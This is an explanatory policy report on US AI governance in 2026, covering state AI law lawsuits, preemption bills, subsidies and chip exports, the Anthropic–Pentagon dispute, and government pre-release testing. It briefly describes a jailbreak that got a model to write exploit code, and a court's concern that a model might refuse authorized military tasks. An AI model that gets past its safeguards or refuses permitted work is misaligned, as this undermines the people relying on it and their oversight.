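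Agencies have been slow to carry out the order. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that agencies had neither completed nor announced three of the steps due on 11 March, including the Commerce list and the trade commission's statement. The list and the broadband notice were still missing when the law firm Proskauer wrote *What President Trump's AI Executive Order 14365 Means for Employers* that spring. The missing list delays much of the rest of the order, because the broadband ban applies to states whose laws are on the list and the communications commission's deadline runs from the list's publication. According to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026), the administration's July proposal against state AI laws specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

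The broadband money remained on hold. The head of the responsible agency promised guidance for the summer on about $20 billion in delayed funds (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026), but in September the agency said not to expect more guidance on non-deployment money soon (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). A separate dispute indicates how much pressure such grants can put on states. According to *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026), California had until 1 November 2026 to accept $1.42 billion for building broadband networks, on terms that would stop it enforcing its internet regulations for 14 years. Those terms concerned internet service, not AI, but Trump's order envisages using grants in the same way.

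### The Colorado lawsuit

The administration's first court case against a state AI law began as a private lawsuit. On 9 April 2026 xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, over SB 24-205, which was due to take effect on 30 June. The company brought six claims under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause and the guarantees of due process and equal protection, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*.

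The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April. It mainly argued that the law violated equal protection by requiring developers to discriminate by race, sex and religion, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026). On this view, a company that must prevent unequal results between groups has to treat people differently according to their group. The department also objected to the law's disclosure requirements as compelled speech. This objection matters more for frontier safety, because a court that accepted it might doubt whether California can make a developer publish a safety framework. However, courts allow many compelled disclosures by businesses, and factual reports about a product's dangers are easier to defend than most.

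Colorado was an obvious first target. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted that Colorado's law was the only state law Trump's order criticized by name. The state had already postponed the law once after complaints from businesses and some consumer advocates.

No court has decided whether the law was constitutional. The latest ruling in the case is a two-page *Minute Order* (2026), which Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado issued on 27 April. Weiser and xAI had jointly asked for the order because the legislature was likely to change the law, though some commentators described it as a court blocking the law. The order requires xAI to ask for a preliminary injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. The injunction would suspend the law during the lawsuit. Weiser may not investigate or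 penalize violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request.

The order covers any replacement passed in the same session, so it applies to SB 26-189. Its wording is not limited to violations by xAI. Colorado's new law will therefore take effect on 1 January 2027, but the attorney general will not be able to enforce it. As the order is worded, he also could not later penalize companies for what they did in the meantime.

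Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, less than three weeks after the order. The lawsuit probably added urgency, but the change was already under way. Businesses had been asking for a narrower law since 2024, and a working group that Polis convened the previous autumn had recommended one. The National Law Review observed that the new law makes many of xAI's claims moot because it removes the duties on discrimination at the center of the case. McDermott still expected both xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law.

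The timetable now depends on Weiser's rules, which he must adopt before 1 January, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. His October draft kept that date for compliance, and he promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted at least twelve months to comply after the rules were final. Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that a promise of restraint does not bind future enforcement.

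xAI had less success in Minnesota, which banned AI tools that produce realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation. The company sued in late July 2026, days before the ban took effect, and the Justice Department backed it, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. The judge refused an emergency order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law's passage to sue, as AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records. The judge did not discuss whether the ban violates free speech. xAI has appealed, and the ban remains in force.

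Neither case has tested a safety rule for frontier models.

### The March 2026 framework

Trump's order also called for a legislative proposal, which the White House published on 20 March 2026 as a short set of recommendations without bill text. Under the proposal, Congress would preempt state laws that place undue burdens on AI. States could no longer regulate AI development, which the White House regards as an inherently interstate activity affecting national security. They also could not penalize a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law. States would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children, their control over where companies build data centers, and their rules on state agencies' own use of AI.

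In return, the framework offers federal measures on child safety, creators' rights, electricity costs and censorship. It recommends against creating a new federal agency for AI, leaving regulation to existing agencies and industry-led standards. It would therefore displace SB 53 and the RAISE Act without an equivalent federal requirement that frontier developers publish safety plans or report incidents. Democrats and safety groups objected mainly to this omission. The child safety measures addressed some concerns that Republicans such as Blackburn had raised in 2025, but not those of governors who wanted to keep regulating AI themselves.

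### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

A draft bill released on 4 June 2026, known as the Great American AI Act, offered more in exchange for preemption. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would preempt state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of frontier developers. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it would also write existing federal AI programs into law. *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (GovTech, 2026) reports that it would extend a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats through fiscal year 2035.

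The draft differs from the 2025 moratorium both in length and in what it offers in return. States would give up some power for a limited time, and the public would get audits of AI developers, which neither California nor New York requires. Both states mostly rely on companies' own accounts of what they do. Whether the trade is good for safety depends on how demanding the audits are and who conducts them. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own plan would add less than one who tests the models independently.

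Three years is also a long time in AI for states to be unable to act, especially if the federal audits proved weak. When the period ended, Congress would be under pressure to renew the preemption, because companies would have organized their work around a single set of rules.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group complained the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Supporters of state authority objected to any pause in that authority, and those who favor light regulation had reason to dislike the audits.

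### Congress after the November 2026 elections

Neither the White House framework nor the June draft had become law when members of Congress left to campaign. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) described growing interest in regulation, with lawmakers of more varied views willing to consider it. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the September recess until Congress passed AI safeguards. But the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

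The elections, in which the AI industry spent heavily, gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. A moratorium like the 2025 one is therefore very unlikely, since Democrats opposed it almost unanimously and will decide which bills reach a vote. Some form of preemption is still possible. Trahan's work on the June draft shows that at least some Democrats would accept a temporary version in exchange for federal duties. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected that the new Congress could produce a federal standard, though the elections would not end the differences between state laws.

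Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) saw the veto in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* as a chance for light regulation that addresses the main public concerns. The veto could just as easily produce a deadlock in which Democrats refuse to preempt state laws without strong federal duties and Trump refuses to sign a bill that contains them.

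A deadlock would favor the states, because their laws stay in force until a court or Congress overrides them. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect two days before the new Congress begins.

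## Land, power, contracts and exports: material help for AI companies

While withdrawing federal safety rules and challenging state ones, the Trump administration offered AI companies faster permits, federal land, tax deductions, contracts and licenses to sell chips abroad. Large companies received most of this help, for reasons that vary by program. Some programs have eligibility rules that exclude small projects, while others are open to every business but are worth most to those that spend the most. A few measures help small firms at least as much as large ones.

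### Permits and federal land

Trump signed Executive Order 14318 on 23 July 2025, the day the AI Action Plan appeared. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new electricity, roughly what 80,000 American homes use. It also covers the infrastructure they depend on, such as power plants, transmission lines and chip factories. A project in these categories qualifies if its sponsor has committed $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, or if it protects national security. Four cabinet secretaries can also designate projects themselves.

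The 100-megawatt minimum is part of the definition of a data center project, so a cabinet secretary cannot designate a smaller data center. The order therefore favors large firms by design. Start-ups could still gain, because most of them rent computing power from companies that own big sites, and more supply could lower the price.

Trump told the Commerce Department to organize financial support for these projects, including loans, grants and agreements to buy what they produce. Agencies had to look for ways to exempt the projects from detailed environmental review, and the Environmental Protection Agency had to adjust its air and water rules to speed up permits. Federal funding that covers less than half of a project's cost normally would not trigger an environmental review by itself.

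Qualifying projects can also enter FAST-41, a program created by a 2015 transportation law. It coordinates federal reviews and publishes a timetable for them. The program's first data center project was an expansion in Richmond by the company QTS, according to *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington research center. A campus in Ohio followed.

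The order also opens federal land to developers, including sites on military bases that the Defense Department can lease competitively. The Energy Department had listed 16 possible sites in April 2025 and later chose four for a first round. At one of them, Savannah River in South Carolina, officials picked the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a data center with its own power supply. The leading AI companies, which do not include QTS or Amentum, would benefit from such projects mainly as tenants.

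Biden had also offered federal land, in a January 2025 order that Trump revoked. Biden's order attached conditions to the leases, including new clean power and national security evaluations of the models developed on the sites. Trump's order requires no testing of models.

### Electricity

Data centers compete for limited capacity on the power grid, and the technology executives Elon Musk and Satya Nadella have called energy a growing bottleneck. The Energy Department offered about $1.9 billion for grid upgrades, such as replacing old power lines with wires that carry more current. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity markets, ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centers and other large users.

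These measures help big AI companies most because of their scale. A better power line serves everyone connected to it, but a company that wants several hundred megawatts gains far more from it than a start-up that runs its models on rented servers. Households could pay for part of the upgrades, depending on how utilities divide the cost.

### Tax deductions for equipment

The help worth the most money is probably a general tax rule. The tax and spending law that Trump signed in July 2025, from which the Senate had removed the moratorium on state AI laws, permanently lets businesses deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year they start using it. The rule covers servers and chips but generally not data center buildings.

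If a profitable company buys $10 billion of servers, deducting the full price immediately cuts its tax bill that year by $2.1 billion at the 21% corporate rate. Under the ordinary five-year schedule, it would save only $420 million in the first year and the rest later. The total deduction is the same either way, so the benefit works like an interest-free loan from the government.

Any business can use the rule, but the leading cloud companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers and have large profits to set the deductions against. A start-up that is losing money has no tax bill to reduce, so it must save its deductions for later years. The same law restored immediate deductions for research done in the United States. That change was more favorable to small businesses, which could claim it retroactively.

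### The Genesis Mission and public computing

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. It directs the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into a platform for research in fields such as energy and materials. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Nvidia, xAI and a few young start-ups.

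The national laboratories benefit most directly. Companies get access to scientists, difficult problems and potential customers. The order has no size threshold like the one for data centers.

Another program, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, gives academic researchers computing power they could not otherwise afford. The Wilson Center reported that the program had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. The Action Plan also proposed a financial market for computing power, which would let smaller users buy it without signing the long contracts that cloud companies prefer. This market was one of the few proposals in the plan that would have helped start-ups more than the companies that already own data centers, but the government had not created it by August 2026.

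### The export program

Executive Order 14320, which Trump also signed on 23 July 2025, set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose export packages that include chips, cloud services, models, security and applications. The Commerce Department chooses which packages receive diplomatic support and help with federal financing.

The requirement to cover every layer favors large firms by design, since very few companies can supply more than one or two layers. A small software company can still join a group led by a bigger company.

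The department had received 78 applications by 27 August 2026 but had not publicly named any winners. Two federal lenders, the Export-Import Bank and the Development Finance Corporation, had prepared to support the program, but the Wilson Center found no public record of either committing money to a selected package.

### What the Action Plan had delivered by August 2026

The Wilson Center checked all 103 recommendations in the Action Plan against public evidence as of 27 August 2026. It counted seven as complete, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress. It could not verify the other 33, though some of that work may be secret.

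"Complete" means only that an agency had produced a public administrative output, such as guidance or a new program. Most of the evidence for the other recommendations was of the same kind. On infrastructure, the Wilson Center found selected sites and funding offers but no completed data centers or delivered megawatts. It also found no measurable cuts in permitting or grid connection times that it could attribute to the plan.

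Private companies built many data centers in the same period without results from the plan, which suggests that the boom did not depend much on it. The Wilson Center blamed the general difficulty of building infrastructure in the United States more than the administration. That seems fair after only thirteen months, because large power projects commonly take several years. The benefits may still come, but so far companies have received only promises of faster construction.

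Safety measures were also slow. The plan had promised an enforceable government-wide rule on screening synthetic DNA orders, but the audit found no sign of one, and a weaker framework from 2024 still applied.

### Chip exports

The United States controls exports of advanced AI chips because a rival could use them for military purposes or to build competing models. Since October 2022 it has required licenses to sell the most powerful chips to China. A week before leaving office, the Biden administration added a worldwide system called the AI diffusion rule. The rule would have let close allies buy chips fairly freely, limited sales to most other countries and continued to block China. It would also have controlled the export of model weights for the most advanced closed models.

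Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. This most helped Nvidia and cloud companies that wanted to build large data centers in places such as the Persian Gulf.

Trump was at first stricter than Biden on sales to China itself. In April 2025 his administration halted exports of Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had designed to stay within the earlier limits. Three months later it reversed the decision, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. That December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25%.

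Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told House committees that the administration had proposed taking 50% of the revenue from the company's chip sales to China, that he had suggested 15%, and that he had eventually accepted 25%, according to transcripts cited in BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026). He called the demand unusual but said Nvidia would comply if the government adopted it through proper procedures and applied it to the whole industry.

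The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a 2018 law bars the government from charging for export license applications. So in January 2026 the administration chose to collect the 25% as an import tariff on the chips, which are made in Taiwan and must pass through the United States for testing before they go to China. Whether or not it is legal, this arrangement gives the government a financial interest in approving sales that it is supposed to judge on security grounds.

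The Commerce Department has licensed Nvidia to sell nearly 580,000 H200 chips to Chinese companies. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to process the licenses faster.

Few of the chips reached China. Kessler told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). This was partly because the Chinese government approves imports case by case, and it let the first H200s through to ByteDance and Tencent only in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside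 mainland China.

Nvidia's sales to China then rose to $2.4 billion in a single quarter, but the company stopped shipping. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reported on 18 November that Nvidia had left Chinese data center revenue out of its next forecast. The US government has also tightened its controls since mid-November, including those on data centers in other countries that Chinese companies use remotely. Nvidia still holds licenses for a very large number of chips but is not using them.

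The Trump administration has kept Biden's basic license requirement for advanced chips, but it dropped the diffusion rule and now licenses chips that Biden's officials would probably have refused. The Wilson Center wrote that Trump had yet to make major revisions to Biden's chip controls, which is true only of the basic license requirement. The change helps Nvidia and, to a lesser extent, AMD, as intended. It does nothing for American start-ups, and it could harm OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by giving their Chinese competitors better hardware.

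### Copyright in training data

Developers train models on enormous numbers of books, articles and images, many of them under copyright. They argue that this is fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Trump supports them, and said in a speech on the day the Action Plan appeared that companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book a model learns from.

The White House's March 2026 proposal to Congress took the same view of the law but recommended leaving the dispute to the courts, which are not bound by that view. It also suggested that Congress consider letting copyright owners negotiate licenses collectively. The US Copyright Office had been more skeptical, concluding in a May 2025 report that some commercial training would go beyond fair use. Trump dismissed the office's director the day after the report came out.

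The early court decisions were mixed. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its permanent library of pirated copies was not. The company later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion.

A broad fair use rule would save the largest developers the most money, because they face the largest claims, but it would matter more to the survival of small ones. OpenAI and Google can afford licensing deals with publishers, while a start-up that had to pay for all its training data might never train a large model. So this is one form of help that does not favor large firms over small ones, though authors and artists would bear the cost.

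### Federal purchasing and defense contracts

The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, has negotiated government-wide deals with AI companies under its OneGov program. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products for $1 for the first year, and Google and xAI charged less. The companies earned almost nothing at these prices, but they gained millions of potential users in government who might be reluctant to switch later.

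A small company cannot easily give its product away, and the slow contracting process is another obstacle. The Wilson Center noted that a start-up may need to raise money twice in the time a new supplier takes to win one federal contract. Anthropic spent 18 months in vetting before it received clearance for top-secret work. Federal purchasing therefore helps large firms because of their size, even though the rules do not exclude small ones.

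In July 2025 the Defense Department's AI office, the CDAO (2025), announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each, though the companies may receive much less.

On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) listed the companies as Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX (which had bought xAI) and Reflection, a well-funded start-up. The agreements were for "lawful operational use", according to Army Times' *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (2026). Anthropic was not included because it had refused similar terms.

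### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

Until early 2026, the government treated Anthropic much like its rivals. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Defense Department had not regarded these limits as a security risk before then, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

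In the fall of 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected that no supplier should have a veto over the military.

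On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If the company refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a designation meant to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The court later observed that these threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

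Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even on work unrelated to defense. In early March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic's defense contract was worth at most $200 million, but the company gave the court evidence that these measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone. The larger threat was the ban on contractors, because many of them were Anthropic's customers.

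Anthropic sued in both California and Washington because different courts hear challenges under the two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing them in public and had not given it a chance to respond first. She also held that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, one of his senior officials had emailed Amodei about a possible contract, writing "we are very close here". The ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

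But Anthropic lost the case in Washington. The appeals court refused in April to suspend the second designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

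The department has a legitimate interest in knowing that a model will work during a military operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a group close to Trump, writing that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That concern would justify buying from another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help with, but not barring contractors from using Claude for unrelated work. Lin also found that the department tests each new model before installing it, and that Anthropic cannot alter or switch off a model after that. The government's record contained no explanation of why those tests would miss a hidden restriction.

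The technology trade group CCIA warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling leaves contractors less certain about what could make them a supply chain risk. A company that depends on federal business may now keep its safety objections private or drop them.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed it as ongoing in mid-November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

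Both rulings remain in effect for now. Civilian agencies may buy from Anthropic, and some worked with it on its Mythos model even during the dispute. However, the administration briefly restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June. The Defense Department may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, and it had stopped using Anthropic's products by early October.

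## The return of government review in 2026

In the spring of 2026 the Trump administration began asking to examine the most capable AI models before companies released them. Officials still opposed general safety rules, but they had become worried about models that are very good at hacking. Over the following months Trump signed an order on early access to such models, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two of them, and six companies signed safety promises at the White House. Congress passed no statute requiring any of this.

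### Mythos and the testing agreements of May 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model could find flaws in major operating systems and applications and exploit them without human help. Anthropic kept it from the public and gave it to about 50 organizations so they could fix their software before attackers found the same flaws.

When Anthropic planned to add about 70 more organizations to the group, the White House objected. Officials cited national security and doubted that the company had enough computing power to serve both the government and its existing users. It is unclear what law would have let them block the plan. By 2 June Anthropic had added another 150 organizations, according to Fortune (2026).

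This was a large change for an administration whose vice president, JD Vance, had told a Paris summit in early 2025 that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* attributed the change to how fast these abilities were spreading, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already matched Mythos and Chinese developers were trying to catch up. White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for vetting new models. The options included a formal government review, though some officials wanted only to see models first, without the power to block them. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the White House cyber office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them.

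The government took a modest first formal step on 5 May, when CAISI, the testing center inside NIST, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center can evaluate these companies' models before and after release, including in classified settings. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, because testing a model that refuses dangerous requests shows little about what it could do if someone got around the refusals. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

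Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted pre-release testing in 2024, and it continued after Trump took office. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that both companies had renegotiated their agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. By May 2026, the testing covered three more large developers and had the White House's attention. The agreements are meant to promote information sharing and "voluntary product improvements", but they do not let CAISI stop a release.

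### The June 2026 order

Trump was ready to sign an order on frontier models in late May, and the White House had invited AI executives to watch. The White House then abruptly postponed the signing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Industry executives had complained that the draft went too far. On 2 June Trump signed a text nearly identical to a draft leaked on 22 May (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*).

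The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable changes. The more important one, according to BGR, cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14. The other gave the Commerce Secretary a consulting role. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* adds that the secretary must act through the director of NIST.

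Much of Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns defense against hackers. Section 2 directs agencies to secure government networks and to help organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. It also directs the Treasury Department to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

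Section 3 deals with the models themselves, and gave officials 60 days to build two things.

**A classified test.** Under section 3(a), agencies develop a secret benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The test measures what a model can do, whereas Biden's order used a computation threshold. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) called the test a sturdier basis for reviewing models than Biden's order. But the test is much narrower. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that tried to evade human control, would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

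The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA director both helps set the standard and judges who meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposed that research centers already working for the Defense Department assess the tests independently.

Under the voluntary framework in Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The period ends when the first outside partners get the model, though news reports often described it as 30 days before public release. Trump set no limit on how long those partners may have the model before everyone else, so the wait before a public launch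 could be longer than a month.

The order also does not say what happens if the government finds something alarming. Officials would have had 30 days to study the model and warn its developer, but section 3 gives them no way to require a fix or a delay.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This prevents officials from citing section 3 as their authority for such a requirement, but it does not forbid agencies to impose one, contrary to Defense One's report. Section 5 leaves intact every power that agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

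Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the order, and Democratic senator Mark Warner welcomed it too, Fortune reported.

### Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic had by then released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards meant to stop people using it for hacking. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter barred the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a license, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg News story carried by News Times (2026). The ban applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

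The law firm Spencer Fane wrote that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply and could not check its users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The Commerce Department can require licenses for exports of civilian technology that a foreign military might use. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States. The department can impose the requirement by sending one company a private "is-informed" letter, without writing a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that it has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concerned particular buyers, while the Anthropic directive covered all foreign nationals. The law firm Mayer Brown's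 *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and to the provision of access to them. A year earlier, the department had dropped Biden's controls on model weights, saying the rule containing them would have stifled American innovation.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the problem was. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and write code demonstrating how to exploit them, according to Spencer Fane.

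Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which GPT-5.5 and other public models could also do. The company said that testers, including the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly. It thought that no developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, and that a rule against them would halt nearly all new releases.

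More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. A senior official complained in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the company had destroyed trust by being unwilling to address the problem. The public evidence favors Anthropic on the technical question, but the government published no evidence of its own, so outsiders cannot judge whether it knew of something worse.

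The restriction was also poorly matched to the danger. The letter barred British hospitals and Anthropic's foreign engineers, although an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a Chinese intelligence officer could. The department probably used export law because it was the quickest power available. Members of Congress noticed the precedent. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick published by Rep. Liccardo's office, said the decision raised important questions for the whole American AI industry.

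The department lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed the organizations on an approved list, and their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. He cited "significant progress" in talks that Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* described as intense and daily. Fable 5 remained restricted. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models and wrote that a license was no longer required.

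In return, DW reported, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The company had joined the government's review process voluntarily before June, but now it had to cooperate to keep its models on sale.

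### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to all its customers on 26 June, but instead gave it to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and promised to work with officials toward a general release as fast as possible. Both statements appear in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

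Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. Semafor described the partners as government-approved, and *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk consultancy Stratfor, says the government vetted them and put OpenAI under pressure. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

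The delay was only about two weeks, and no public document required it. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a large customer. But a rival had just lost its two best models for what officials saw as ignoring the government's concerns, so even a polite request would have put some pressure on OpenAI.

### The unpublished framework

The 60 days that Trump had allowed for the framework ended on 1 August. On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the official would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it. White House staff went through it with companies on 4 August.

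Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported, citing three people familiar with the discussions, that only participating companies would see the framework's text. The AI Now Institute listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. Outsiders therefore do not know how the government will protect companies' secrets during a test, who can become a trusted partner, or whether an allied government could qualify.

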